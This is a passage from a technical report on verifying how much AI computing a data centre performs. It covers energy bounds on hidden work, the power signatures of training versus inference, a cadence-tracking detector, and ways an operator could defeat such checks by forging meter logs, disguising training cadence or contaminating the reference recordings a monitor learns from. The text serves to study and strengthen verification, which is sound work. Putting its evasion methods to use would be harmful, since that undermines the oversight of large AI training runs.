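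### One second on an A100

Suppose the operator declares work in 16-bit numbers, and the verifier can confirm the format. Kimpson and colleagues measured energy use of 1.10 to 2.19 pJ per operation for such work. To estimate the overhead, they measured the chip cold, loaded with data, and just after heavy use. They then widened the range by 5 percent at each end to allow for meter error, which gave 59.8 to 101 watts.

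Increasing amounts of hidden work were added to a fixed ten-second schedule to measure how much the total energy rose. This increase excludes overhead, which the chip would have drawn anyway. Hidden 8-bit operations used at least 0.51 pJ each.

The worst case occurs when the declared work takes 42 percent of the chip's capacity, or 131 trillion operations in one second:

1. At the highest cost, the declared work would use 287 joules. With the highest overhead, the verifier has to accept a total of up to 388.
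2. At the lowest cost, the declared work uses only 144 joules, which saves 143. Keeping the overhead low saves another 41.
3. The spare 184 joules are enough for about 361 trillion hidden operations at 0.51 pJ each.
4. The free 58 percent of the second has room for 362 trillion hidden operations at the 8-bit peak rate, so they fit.

Dividing 361 trillion by the 16-bit capacity of 312 trillion gives a β of 1.16. The same formulas give smaller values when the chip is less busy or busier:

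| Declared share of capacity | Energy cap | Capacity cap | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 1.80 | 0.47 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 75% | 1.86 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 2.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The worst case is close to an ordinary declaration, since Baker and colleagues say that training runs commonly reach around 50 percent of a chip's theoretical peak. But such a run may still occupy the chip all the time, because it spends part of each step waiting for data. To free half the chip's time, the operator would have to run the declared work much more efficiently than other operators do.

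### Hidden work in an actual test

The bound assumes that the operator can make the declared work, the overhead and the hidden work as energy-efficient as possible at the same time, which may be impossible on a real chip. To test how much work an operator could hide in practice, Kimpson and colleagues compared pairs of ten-second runs on another A100. In the honest run, the chip did a set number of 16-bit multiplications on data that takes more energy to multiply, then idled. In the cheating run, it did the same number on data that takes less energy, then did enough hidden 8-bit work to use about as much energy in total as the honest run. A cheating run passed if it used less energy than the honest average plus three standard deviations.

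When the declared work took 10 percent of the chip's capacity, the paired runs used about 1,291 and 1,279 joules, a difference of 0.9 percent, and the hidden work took 0.19 of capacity. When the declared work took 21.6 percent, the hidden work took 0.41. If the verifier has only a meter and a confirmed number format, the true worst case for this chip is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

The runs could not go much further because the researchers' programs were slower than the published peak rates. The 8-bit program ran at 308 trillion operations a second instead of 624 trillion, so a cheating run above about 24 percent no longer fit into ten seconds. Using measured rates for both formats lowers the worst case from 1.16 to 0.91, but a more skilled programmer might write faster programs.

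The 0.41 figure probably overstates how much useful work an operator could hide. Each hidden operation used 0.54 pJ, almost the same as multiplying 8-bit zeros, which produces nothing useful. When Kimpson and colleagues instead hid a layer of a real language model processing real text, each operation used at least about 2.5 pJ. At 2.5 pJ per operation, the energy that covered 0.41 of a chip's capacity would cover only about 0.09.

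### Knowledge that narrows the bound

A verifier who knows more about the declared or hidden work can lower β considerably. Each row below keeps the knowledge from the rows above it:

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Worst-case β |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from running it again | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much as the language-model layer | 0.071 |
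| The chip was warm and loaded throughout | 0.059 |

Rerunning the declared work on the verifier's own chips and measuring its energy gives the largest reduction. This replaces the range of 1.10 to 2.19 pJ with a single figure and a small margin for differences between chips. Kimpson and colleagues assume a margin of 0.05 pJ, and measurements on three more A100s, which agreed to within 2 to 3 percent, support that margin for identical chips. With the 0.2 pJ margin they suggest for chips from different makers, β would be about 0.54.

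Running the work again helps only if the verifier knows what clock speed the operator used. Otherwise the operator could have run the same work at a different voltage, and β stays near 1. The verifier could get the clock speed from tamper-resistant reports by the chip, a rule that locks every clock at the site, or an antenna that picks up the chip's radio emissions. None of these is ready to use, so the three lower figures in the table depend on information verifiers cannot yet get. Uncertainty about clock speed may also make the 1.16 too low, because the chip's clock stayed within 3 percent of one speed while the researchers measured the energy used by declared work.

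The 0.071 figure holds only if the operator wants to run hidden work that resembles the two versions of the language-model layer that Kimpson and colleagues tested, or that uses at least as much energy per operation. This assumption is reasonable if the verifier is worried about secret AI training, but it does not cover every useful program. If the verifier makes the same assumption but does not rerun the declared work, the formula gives about 0.40.

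A more cautious assumption is that hidden training would use 16-bit numbers, because 8-bit integers are a poor choice for training an advanced model from scratch. This assumption lowers the worst case from 1.16 to 0.66, or to 0.23 if the verifier also reruns the declared work.

The last reduction in β, to 0.059, comes from excluding the low overhead of a cold chip, since a chip that is busy for the whole period cannot be cold. Uncertainty about the overhead still accounts for about 70 percent of β. A trusted measurement of the overhead would cut β to 0.030.

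All these figures are for a single chip, and Kimpson and colleagues do not have a formula for a whole facility. Baker and colleagues show that an operator with thousands of chips can also hide computation by misreporting which chips did which work. Suppose one server can do either 100 units of job A or 200 of job B for the same energy, while another can do 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator claims that each server did its less efficient job, for a total of 100 units of A and 100 of B. In fact, each did its more efficient job, so the operator has 200 units of each and can hide the undeclared 100. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring operators to assign jobs to servers in a nearly efficient way.

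### If the meter or the declaration is false

Kimpson and colleagues assume that the operator cannot forge the meter readings. An operator who can forge them can subtract the energy used by hidden work, which removes the energy cap and leaves only the capacity cap. For a chip with declared work at 10 percent of capacity, β then rises from 0.47 to 1.80. At 42 percent or more, β does not change, because the chip's free time already limits hidden work as tightly as energy does.

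This is a serious weakness for a verifier who relies on the operator's telemetry. Before using the energy cap, the verifier needs its own sealed meter, or at least a utility meter that agrees with the records. With a utility meter, uncertainty about cooling and conversion losses widens the overhead range. Kimpson and colleagues avoided that uncertainty by reading the A100's internal energy counter, but a hostile operator might be able to alter it.

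They also hold only if the declared work really ran. If the operator in the one-second example skips the declared work and presents results obtained elsewhere, it has up to 328 joules and the whole second for hidden work. That is enough for 624 trillion 8-bit operations, twice the number of 16-bit operations the chip can perform in a second.

A meter reading can sometimes disprove the declaration. The declared 131 trillion operations would need at least 100 joules, plus about 60 for overhead, so a genuine reading of 130 watts over one second would show that the chip did not do them all. A reading of 200 watts would be consistent with the declaration, but other work could have used the same energy. To confirm that the chip did the declared work, the verifier would have to repeat samples of it or demand cryptographic proof.

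### Idle and maximum power from a chip count

A cruder check avoids energy per operation altogether. If the verifier knows how many chips are installed and switched on, their total power cannot be lower than their idle power or higher than their maximum. The computing equipment's energy use over any period must therefore satisfy

number of servers × idle power × time ≤ energy ≤ number of servers × maximum power × time

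Vercellino and colleagues measured an average of 72.5 watts for an idle H100 and 64 watts for each idle CPU. A server with eight H100s and two of these CPUs would therefore draw at least 0.7 kilowatts when idle, before counting fans and memory. At the 10.2-kilowatt maximum per server given earlier, the 100-megawatt site could hold about 9,800 of these servers, which together would draw at least 6.9 megawatts when idle and at most 100 megawatts. Switches and storage outside the servers need a separate allowance.

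These limits are wide, but they hold whatever the chips are computing, even if the declared work never ran. They can also expose a forged record. If the operator reports 95 megawatts but inspectors count only 8,000 servers, which can draw at most 81.6 megawatts, then the record is false or something else is using the power. If the operator reports 5 megawatts with all 9,800 servers switched on, the figure is too low even for idle machines.

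The verifier needs to know the exact chip model. NVIDIA sells versions of the A100 with maximum power ratings of 250, 300 and 400 watts, and its newer B200 can draw 1,000 watts. Operators can also set a lower power limit in software. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) finds that running chips slightly below full power can increase a cluster's total output, because the same power supply can support more chips. The verifier should use the hardware's maximum, since the operator can change a software setting at any time.

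The idle limit also depends on what "idle" means. Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, recorded power every second for 31 days on 756 chips at a university. One chip drew about 35 watts with no program loaded, but about 110 watts with a program loaded and waiting. A verifier that used the higher figure as the minimum could wrongly accuse an operator whose chips had no program loaded. Even the lower figure is too high if the operator switches off chips it reports as idle.

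Accurately reported energy totals are usually well within the limits. The university's chips used 41.6 percent of the energy they would have used at maximum power. In simulations by Vercellino and colleagues, two types of data center drew 73 and 80 percent of their rated power when every server was busy. At a 100-megawatt site, that would leave 20 to 27 megawatts for undeclared machines before the total reached the maximum. A plausible total also doesn't show that the machines are AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) puts the draw of 10,000 H100s or their equivalent at about 10 megawatts and notes that other facilities have loads of the same size.

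A chip's maximum power can also tighten the β bound. If hidden work uses as much energy as the language-model layer, the worst case of 0.40 occurs when the declared work takes 80 percent of an A100's capacity. The highest honest total would then average about 650 watts, but the chip can draw only 400. This limit lowers the worst case to roughly a quarter of the chip's capacity.

A chip count also limits computation directly. *Otus Supercomputer* (2025) lists the H100's peak rate as 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would need at least 117 days to do 10^26 operations, the threshold above which a US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report a training run. An operator that had only those chips and used 16-bit numbers could not have crossed the threshold in three months, regardless of its power records.

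Baker and colleagues suggest a way to combine these limits with the declaration. The verifier uses power readings only to count how many hours each chip was active, then calculates how many hours the declared work should have taken:

expected chip-hours = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × expected utilization)

Performing 10^25 operations on H100s at 50 percent utilization takes about 5.6 million chip-hours. If the chips were active for 8 million chip-hours, the operator has to explain the other 2.4 million. It may have used them for a hidden second project, or its engineers may have reached only 35 percent utilization. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier could help honest operators run their work more efficiently, which would leave fewer hours to explain.

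## Comparing load curves with real training and inference

An operator that trains a model and reports the work as inference can leave its energy total unchanged, so the verifier has to look at how power use varies over time. Chips that train a model together work in lockstep, while inference servers respond to separate customers, so their load curves differ. This difference can help a verifier judge whether a submitted curve is realistic, and it can also reveal hidden training, but only in readings that the operator can't forge.

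### How training draws power

A training run repeats one step, called an iteration, many thousands of times. Each chip processes its share of a batch of data in a forward pass, which computes predictions, and a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the model's parameters. The chips then exchange results and update the parameters before any of them starts the next iteration.

*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), by a team from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, includes power readings from a large training job on H100 racks. Chips draw close to their maximum power while computing and can fall close to idle while exchanging results. These dips recur at intervals from under a second to tens of seconds, depending on the size of the job. Most of the variation in the readings lies between 0.2 and 3 hertz.

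Engineers who study the effect on the grid have turned such measurements into a model. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, give each iteration a high-power phase and a low-power phase:

length of iteration = 1 ÷ [cadence × (1 + timing variation)]

power in high phase = normal power × (1 + level variation + fast noise)

power in low phase = normal power × (1 − drop + fast noise)

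The timing, the depth of the drop and the noise all change at random from one iteration to the next. Ko and Zhu chose their values from published measurements, with separate figures for fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a particular task:

| | Training | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Iterations per second | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Share of each iteration at high power | 55 to 80% | 70 to 90% |
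| Average drop in the low phase | 30% | 80% |
| Typical variation in timing | 10% | 10% |
| Typical variation in power level | 5% | 3% |
| Fast noise in the high phase | 2 to 5% | 1 to 3% |

The size of the drop is uncertain. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) assumes an H100 falls from 700 watts to about 100, which would make the load of 100,000 chips swing by 66.7 megawatts, including power-supply losses. With Ko and Zhu's 30 percent drop, the same chips would swing by about 23 megawatts. The load's shape also varies, and *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) distinguishes brief dips in an otherwise high load, bursts separated by short idle periods, and a sustained square wave. It also mentions a faster ripple of 5 to 30 hertz while the chips are computing.

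The most detailed public recordings are much smaller. Vercellino and colleagues measured the power of up to 64 H100s every 0.1 seconds while they fine-tuned a language model and trained an image generator. Power rose for about the first three minutes of fine-tuning, as the machines loaded the model and data. The program then paused every 48 iterations to evaluate the model. Evaluation was much more disruptive for the image generator, whose load moved between about 12 and 48 kilowatts at the largest scale.

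In both jobs, the standard deviation of the total power grew in proportion to the number of servers. A verifier can test for this, because fluctuations in unrelated servers partly cancel out, so the standard deviation of their total grows only with the square root of the number of servers. If each of 10,000 servers has a standard deviation of 1 kilowatt, the standard deviation of their total is 10 megawatts when they fluctuate together but only 0.1 megawatts when they fluctuate independently. A forger who adds separate random noise to each server's log will produce a total that is far too smooth for a training run.

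Saving the model and recovering from failures cause longer interruptions. Training programs periodically save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, so they can resume after a fault. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025) includes a recording in which power holds steady during training and falls sharply at each checkpoint. When a chip fails, the whole job usually has to stop. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 H100s, or about one every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour. A record of a months-long training run with no interruptions would therefore be suspicious.

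The iteration rate also drifts because every iteration waits for the slowest chip. An overheating chip or a congested network link can cut the speed of a whole run by tens of percent, for periods ranging from tens of seconds to hours. Over a day, temperature changes alter the speed by another 1 or 2 percent.

### How inference draws power

An inference server takes requests as they arrive. It processes each new prompt in a short stage called prefill, which draws a lot of power, then generates the answer piece by piece in a longer stage called decoding. Modern servers add and remove requests at every step of decoding, so their power varies from second to second but without the regular rhythm of a training run. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) also reports that inference doesn't create the repeated facility-wide swings that training does.

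Vercellino and colleagues ran a language model on a server with four H100s and sent it requests at different rates. The server's power leveled off near 2.8 kilowatts at about 25 requests a second, although its GPUs and CPUs were rated for a combined 3.52 kilowatts. A log that shows a busy server's power continuing to rise in proportion to requests would therefore be wrong. Vercellino and colleagues also cite measurements from Microsoft's cloud, where a training cluster's peak load came within about 3 percent of the power set aside for it, while inference clusters left about 21 percent unused at peak.

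Power use at an inference site rises and falls with customer demand over the day and week. In a one-year simulation of a 1-megawatt inference site, based on the timing of real requests to Microsoft's cloud, power rose after 9 a.m., fell after 10 p.m., and was lower at weekends. This cycle weakened as the site got busier, because the servers were already at their limit for much of the day.

A daily cycle doesn't prove that a site runs inference. Vercellino and colleagues also simulated a 10-megawatt site where many users submitted small training and fine-tuning jobs. Its load tended to rise after 8 a.m. and peak after 4 p.m., because people submit more jobs during the day. Inference contrasts most clearly with a single very large training run, which continues overnight.

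### What an invented curve must reproduce

A forger has to get the variation right on every time scale that the log covers:

| Time scale | Large training run | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Under a second | Brief overshoots and fast ripple while chips compute | Short bursts as servers read prompts |
| One second to tens of seconds | Dips on all servers at once, slightly irregular in timing | Irregular variation with no steady cadence |
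| Minutes to hours | Pauses for checkpoints and evaluation; drifting cadence | Gradual changes with demand |
| Hours to days | Sudden stops, followed by restarts that take minutes | Single servers fail with little effect on the total |
| Days to weeks | Nearly constant load between interruptions | Daily and weekly cycles, weaker at busy sites |

The verifier should treat these as typical features, since the public evidence is limited. Ko and Zhu could not check their model against a real facility because operators keep such measurements secret. The production readings from Choukse and colleagues cover only a few minutes and, as Vercellino and colleagues point out, omit absolute power levels. An honest operator with unusual software might produce a curve that matches none of the published ones.

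If the operator declares training, the declaration also predicts the cadence. A forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations for each parameter and each token (a piece of text), and a backward pass takes twice as many, so

seconds per iteration ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens per batch ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip)

Suppose the operator declares a model with 400 billion parameters, batches of 16 million tokens, and 16,000 H100s that each perform 400 trillion operations a second. A training iteration should take about six seconds. If the submitted curve repeats every second and each repetition is a full iteration, every chip would have to perform 2,400 trillion operations a second, more than twice the H100's peak rate for 16-bit numbers. The verifier would still need to know how the program divides its work, because an iteration may consist of several smaller rounds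 of computing that each leave a dip in the curve.

### Why a utility meter misses the cadence

Utilities typically monitor large customers' power in intervals of 5 to 15 minutes. A meter that averages over an interval adds up the high and low phases, and they cancel almost completely. For a smooth wave, the fraction of the swing that remains is

fraction remaining = |sin(π × frequency × interval)| ÷ (π × frequency × interval)

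with the frequency in hertz and the interval in seconds. At one cycle a second and a 15-minute interval, the result is at most 1 ÷ (900π), or 0.035 percent. A 23-megawatt swing would leave no more than 8 kilowatts, while a meter accurate to 0.5 percent could be wrong by 500 kilowatts at a 100-megawatt site. Readings 15 minutes apart are also far too sparse to show the timing of a one-second wave.

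An operator could therefore add an invented cadence to its own log, or remove a real one, without contradicting the electricity bill. Longer events do show up in utility data. If a 100-megawatt site falls to 25 megawatts for a one-minute checkpoint, the 15-minute average drops by 5 megawatts. A ten-minute restart at 25 megawatts, if it falls within one interval, lowers the average by 50 megawatts. The verifier can compare these drops with the stops and restarts in the operator's job log.

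The same formula shows how fast a dedicated meter must be. Averaging over half a second keeps 64 percent of a one-hertz swing, but averaging over a full second removes it because every reading covers exactly one cycle.

### Tracking the cadence at the facility meter

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated the power draw of a whole facility in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* to find out whether a fast meter could reveal hidden training. In the honest case, a large inference service used 90 percent of the facility's computing power, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs shared the rest. In the dishonest case, one large training run replaced the inference. They used Ko and Zhu's model for training and built their own for inference. In the inference model, power varied more strongly than in training but without a regular rhythm.

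The obvious test is to look for a peak at one frequency. It works poorly because the cadence drifts during the measurement and spreads the peak over many frequencies. Kimpson and colleagues instead adapted a method that sonar operators and gravitational-wave astronomers use to follow a wandering tone:

1. Take five minutes of readings, subtract their average, and cut them into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
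2. Calculate how much each frame's power varies at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz, spaced a sixteenth of a hertz apart.
3. Divide each result by the median for its frame and take the natural logarithm. This gives the contrast, which is high where one frequency stands out.
4. Find the path through the frames, with one frequency in each, that has the highest total contrast after subtracting a penalty of 1 for every step up or down in frequency.
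5. Divide that total by the number of frames to get the score, and flag the window if the score exceeds a threshold.

As a formula,

score = (total contrast along the path − number of frequency steps) ÷ number of frames

The penalty stops the path from jumping between random peaks. If the variation at one frequency is 20 times the median, its contrast is about 3. Moving one step carries a penalty of 1, so it improves the path only if the contrast there is higher by more than 1 (a peak at least 2.7 times as strong) or if it leads to stronger peaks in later frames. There are 23^36 possible paths, but the Viterbi algorithm avoids trying them all by keeping only the best path to each frequency in each frame.

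Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold at about 0.91 so that the tracker would flag 1 percent of honest five-minute windows. One example of inference scored 0.73, because the algorithm always finds some best path, even in noise.

When the operator did not try to hide, the tracker detected every training window with little or moderate drift, and 96 percent of those with extreme drift. A test for a fixed peak detected 98 percent without drift, but only 59 percent when the cadence drifted by about 0.1 hertz and 23 percent at 0.4 hertz. A benchmark test that used the exact average spectra of both simulations detected every window, so a better detector could improve on the tracker by at most 4 percentage points.

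The tracker has three requirements for the readings:

- The meter must take at least two readings a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33 percent.
- Each reading must average over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, detection fell to 32 percent even at 20 readings a second.
- The wiring and power equipment between the chips and the meter must not suppress the cadence. When they removed 90 percent or more of the signal near 1 hertz, detection fell to between 45 and 63 percent.

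Two readings a second are enough only if the meter has no anti-alias filter. At that rate, a meter can correctly measure frequencies up to 1 hertz. Without a filter, higher frequencies appear at a false lower frequency, so a cadence of 1.3 hertz would appear at 0.7 hertz, where the tracker could still find it. Many meters filter out these higher frequencies to avoid false readings. A meter with a sharp filter would need about 3.4 readings a second, twice the highest frequency in the search band.

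These requirements are modest for an electricity meter, but the results come entirely from simulations. The false-alarm rate is also only as reliable as the model of inference, which Kimpson and colleagues did not check against a real service. They recommend using recordings from the facility to set the threshold, made while it is known to be free of large training runs.

Another weakness is that the search band excludes cadences slower than 0.3 hertz, or one iteration every 3.3 seconds. The six-second iterations in the example above would repeat at 0.17 hertz, and Choukse and colleagues describe swings tens of seconds apart. The published tracker might therefore miss an honest operator's largest run, unless smaller rounds within each iteration produced a faster cadence. Kimpson and colleagues say a verifier could extend the band downward by using longer frames, but they did not test this.

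### Disguised training over a whole day

An operator that knows about the tracker might try to disrupt the cadence. Kimpson and colleagues simulated eight general ways of doing so, at a total of 46 settings. The tracker still caught at least 95 percent of windows at 43 of those settings. Only making the amount of work in each iteration extremely irregular hid most windows, and the strongest version hid 73 percent.

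That disguise made a model learn less from the same data, though it didn't slow the chips. When Kimpson and colleagues trained a language model this way, it needed 93 percent more computing to reach the same quality as ordinary training. Adjusting the training settings for the disguise reduced the extra computing only to 81 percent. The model had just 30 million parameters, so we don't know how much extra computing an advanced model would need.

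A frontier training run lasts weeks, which gives the verifier many chances to catch it. But a day contains 288 five-minute windows, and at a 1 percent false-alarm rate, about three of them would raise an alarm at an honest site. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the windows into one sequential test, which accumulates evidence and can stop at any time. For each window, they compared the score with those of 5,000 simulated honest windows:

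p = (1 + number of honest windows with an equal or higher score) ÷ 5,001

evidence = 1 ÷ (2 × √p)

The verifier multiplies the evidence from successive windows and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. A window with an ordinary score, say p = 0.5, multiplies the product by 0.71. A window with p = 0.01 multiplies it by 5. A window that scores above all 5,000 honest windows multiplies it by 35, so two of those at the start would raise an alarm.

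The evidence from an honest window averages about 1, so the product does not tend to grow. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000, however long the verifier watches. In 2,000 simulated honest days, the test raised three false alarms, which is consistent with that limit. The guarantee requires the windows to be independent, and a real site might violate this by running one unusual but legitimate service for weeks, which would push many scores up together.

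When runs used the disguise that hid 73 percent of windows, the test detected 44 percent of them within an hour, 75 percent within six hours and 87 percent within a day. Of the 200 runs, 26 went undetected for the full day. In 25 of those, the evidence did not grow on average, so the test would probably never detect them, however long it ran. These runs happened to have cadences at which the disguise worked especially well.

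### Other loads with a regular cycle

The tracker detects a regular cycle, but work other than training can have one too. Kimpson and colleagues generated power curves for five loads that train nothing, including a program unrelated to AI that alternated between heavy and light work, an inference service that received requests in regular waves, and a program that performed every step of training but discarded the result. They tested three classifiers that each combined several features of the curve, and every classifier labeled each of the five loads as training at least 97 percent of the time.

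Some ordinary inference could cause the same problem. Processing millions of stored documents in equal batches, or dedicating a group of servers to prefill, may repeat the same computation and data transfer in a steady cycle. Hardware can also create a cycle. When the load on a single A100 varied, the chip's power management added a component between 0.31 and 0.45 hertz, inside the tracker's band. This should matter less at a large site, because the controllers on different chips are not synchronized. Their combined effect would grow with the square root of the number of chips, while the signal from a training run's cadence grows in direct proportion.

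Gravitational-wave observatories keep lists of frequencies that their own equipment produces, and a verifier could do the same for each facility. Inspectors would need access to the hardware to compile the list, and a dishonest operator could try to train at a listed frequency.

An agreement may also allow some training, such as fine-tuning or training runs below a certain size. The tracker may then detect legitimate work, but it can't measure how much computing that work involves. The energy total sets only a loose bound on that amount, as the previous section showed.

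### Measurements on individual chips

Readings from single chips contain much more detail, and three studies from 2026 used them to identify training.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature, memory use and data traffic. They recorded these once a second during 1,404 runs of training, inference and unrelated work, then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of hundreds of decision trees. The facility tracker needs more frequent readings than this, but the classifier also had memory and data-traffic readings, which a facility meter can't provide. The classifier wrongly flagged as training about 3 percent of windows that contained none.

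Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds designing disguises and retraining the classifier to recognize them. It identified training under a new kind of disguise about 95 percent of the time on average when the disguise's designer had not seen how the classifier worked. When the designer had seen this, the rate was between 43 and 87 percent. Training spread over several chips was easier to detect, at 99.6 percent or more, partly because the chips had to exchange data.

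Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided the chip's own readings because an operator's software could invent them or replay old ones. They clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded five-second samples from 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. The parameter update at the end of each training iteration was the easiest part to recognize. It draws less power than the steps around it and has a distinctive frequency pattern. They also tried four ways to disguise training, which slowed it by 28 to 69 percent in the four models they list. Only one disguise made training difficult for the classifier to detect, and adding a rule based on the brief power dip during the update raised detection in that case to at least 98 percent.

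Unlike these classifiers, the monitor that Kimpson described in November 2026 learned only the declared work and flagged anything else.

| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Nine readings reported by the chip | Supply current | Supply current |
| Readings per second | 1 | About 10 million | About 200,000 |
| Hardware | Nine Nvidia models | One H200 | One H200 |
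| Data | About 117 chip-hours | 930 ordinary and 680 disguised samples | 23.4 hours |
| Learns from | Labeled examples | Labeled examples | Declared work only |
| Main result | 98.2% accuracy | 97% accuracy | At least 99.9% of prohibited windows flagged |
| Hardest new disguise | 43 to 87% detected | 48 to 88%, or at least 98% with the extra rule | At least 99.9% detected |

Kimpson's experiment left out the kind of disguise that was hardest to detect in the other two studies, so its higher figures do not show that its method is better. It also used only one model, with 168 million parameters, whereas Gargiulo and Kulp's models had 4 to 21 billion.

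Classifiers can also fail on honest workloads that they were not developed on. Kimpson applied two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp to new recordings from an H200. One labeled every window of declared prefill as training. The other mislabeled only 2.4 percent of those windows, but it missed all the training in one run where training and inference shared the chip.

### When the reference recordings are wrong

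Kimpson's monitor is trained on one set of recordings of declared work. A separate set determines the alarm threshold, which is the score that only 5 percent of those recordings exceed. The monitor raises an alarm only when it flags three of five successive windows, so that it doesn't react to a single odd reading.

With good recordings, the detector caught all 188 episodes of hidden training on the test day. The episodes lasted from five seconds to four minutes, and the median detection delay was three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but more than eight of those hours were idle. The test included less than half an hour of inference, so the false-alarm rate on a busy server remains uncertain.

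If inspectors forget to record some declared work, the mistake can be obvious. When Kimpson left idling out of both the set the monitor learned from and the set used to choose its alarm threshold, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the chip's idle time. The result was much worse when idling was missing only from the first set. The monitor gave idling high scores because it was unfamiliar, and those scores in the second set pushed the threshold above the scores for training. The monitor missed all 188 training episodes and raised no alarm on declared inference or idling.

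An operator can cause the same silent failure deliberately by training while the inspectors make the recordings. Kimpson mixed 18 five-second windows of training (90 seconds) with 340 legitimate windows in the set that determined the threshold. The monitor then missed every window of a run in which training shared the chip with inference. A routine test would not have exposed the problem, because the monitor still flagged more than 99 percent of ordinary training. The monitor no longer detected even a normal fine-tuning run when training made up 7 percent of the data used to fit it.

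Inspectors therefore have to control what the chips do while they record. They also need recordings from several days, because a test based on a short reference recording from one day flagged 29 percent of the same kind of inference on other days. They should then test the monitor with training that closely resembles declared work, since a monitor that detects obvious training can still miss subtler cases.

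### Power smoothing and batteries

Load curves from real training are also becoming flatter, because large power swings can damage generators and disturb the grid. Choukse and colleagues describe the kind of limit that a utility might impose on power variation between 0.1 and 20 hertz. The periodic swings that a verifier looks for fall within that range, so a data center that complies with the limit has to suppress them.

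Operators can smooth the load with software. Choukse and colleagues built a program called Firefly that gives chips extra arithmetic to do when their activity drops. It could hold power at levels up to the chip's rated maximum and slowed training by less than 5 percent, but the extra arithmetic wasted energy. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes similar software that the company has tested on real training jobs.

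Newer hardware can do this without running extra programs. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes racks that limit how fast power rises when a job starts. During the job, capacitors in the rack's power supplies charge when power demand is low and discharge when it is high. If the job stops suddenly, the chips keep drawing power and then reduce it gradually. In a test with a large language model, the power supplies cut the rack's peak demand by 30 percent and removed most of the fast variation. A restart may therefore look like a gentle slope in a genuine log, and a short restart may not appear at all.

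The capacitors hold 65 joules for each chip. The storage needed to flatten a regular cycle is

energy = drop in power × share of time at high power × share at low power × length of cycle

For a chip that falls from 1,000 watts to 700 for three tenths of every second, this comes to 300 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 1, or 63 joules. With six-second iterations it would be 378 joules, so capacitors of this size would remove the one-second pattern but leave much of the six-second one. Larger batteries could remove both. A 100-megawatt load with the same one-second pattern needs only 1.75 kilowatt-hours of storage, far less than an electric car's battery holds, but the equipment would have to handle tens of megawatts and charge and discharge every second.

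A flat curve is therefore weak evidence of anything, because it might come from training behind a battery, a busy inference service or a forged log. Oracle claims that the smoothing hardware in some new Nvidia racks lasts only one or two years, depending on use, so an honest site's curve could be smooth one year and jagged later.

Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate storage large enough to flatten the load completely, but they suggest placing a meter between the storage and the chips, where it would still record the cadence, or on the storage itself, which has to charge and discharge once per iteration. Either meter is easy to place if the storage is a large battery outside the computing hall. If it consists of capacitors inside the rack, as in the GB300, the verifier would need a sensor in each rack it wants to check. Either meter would help less against software that keeps the chips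 busy. In the simulations, raising power during the low phases never hid training from the tracker, but no one appears to have tried the tracker on a real facility that uses such software.

### The operator's logs and the verifier's sensor

The detection rates above don't apply to files that the operator supplies. Kimpson and colleagues assume a sealed meter that belongs to the verifier, and the two current-probe studies assume that the operator can't touch the probe. Rahman and Tajdari used the chip's own readings, but their results hold against an operator only if the chip prevents tampering, signs each reading so that nobody can replace it or reuse an old one, and proves that the monitoring software is genuine. Without those protections, an operator can train a model while sending the verifier an inference log from the previous week.

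The operator's logs are still useful for testing a specific declaration. If they are detailed enough, the verifier can check whether:

- the cadence fits the declared model, batch size and number of chips;
- the servers assigned to a training job dip and stop together;
- stops in the power record match restarts in the job log;
- the fast readings average out to the utility's 15-minute figures.

Many operators record rack power only every few seconds or once a minute, which is too slow to show a load cycle that repeats every second. Chip readings taken once a second can clearly show a six-second cycle, but not a one-second cycle. The verifier should request the original readings, because averaging removes most of the evidence.

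These checks can catch a careless forger, but the material for a convincing training curve is public. Ko and Zhu publish their formulas and settings, and anyone can download the recordings from Vercellino and colleagues. A forger could use them to generate a cadence, add checkpoints and failures, and adjust the averages to match the bill. An operator with several halls can do something even easier and submit genuine inference readings from one hall as the record of another.

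A verifier can make it harder to falsify rack logs without metering every chip. A clamp meter around the main supply cable, if it takes readings fast enough, records the combined load of everything behind it. The operator's rack logs then have to add up to that total second by second, after allowing for cooling, losses and storage. If a hall were really training, the regular power swings of training would still appear in the total, even if the operator replaced that hall's log with a perfect recording of inference.

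## Digit tests for invented numbers

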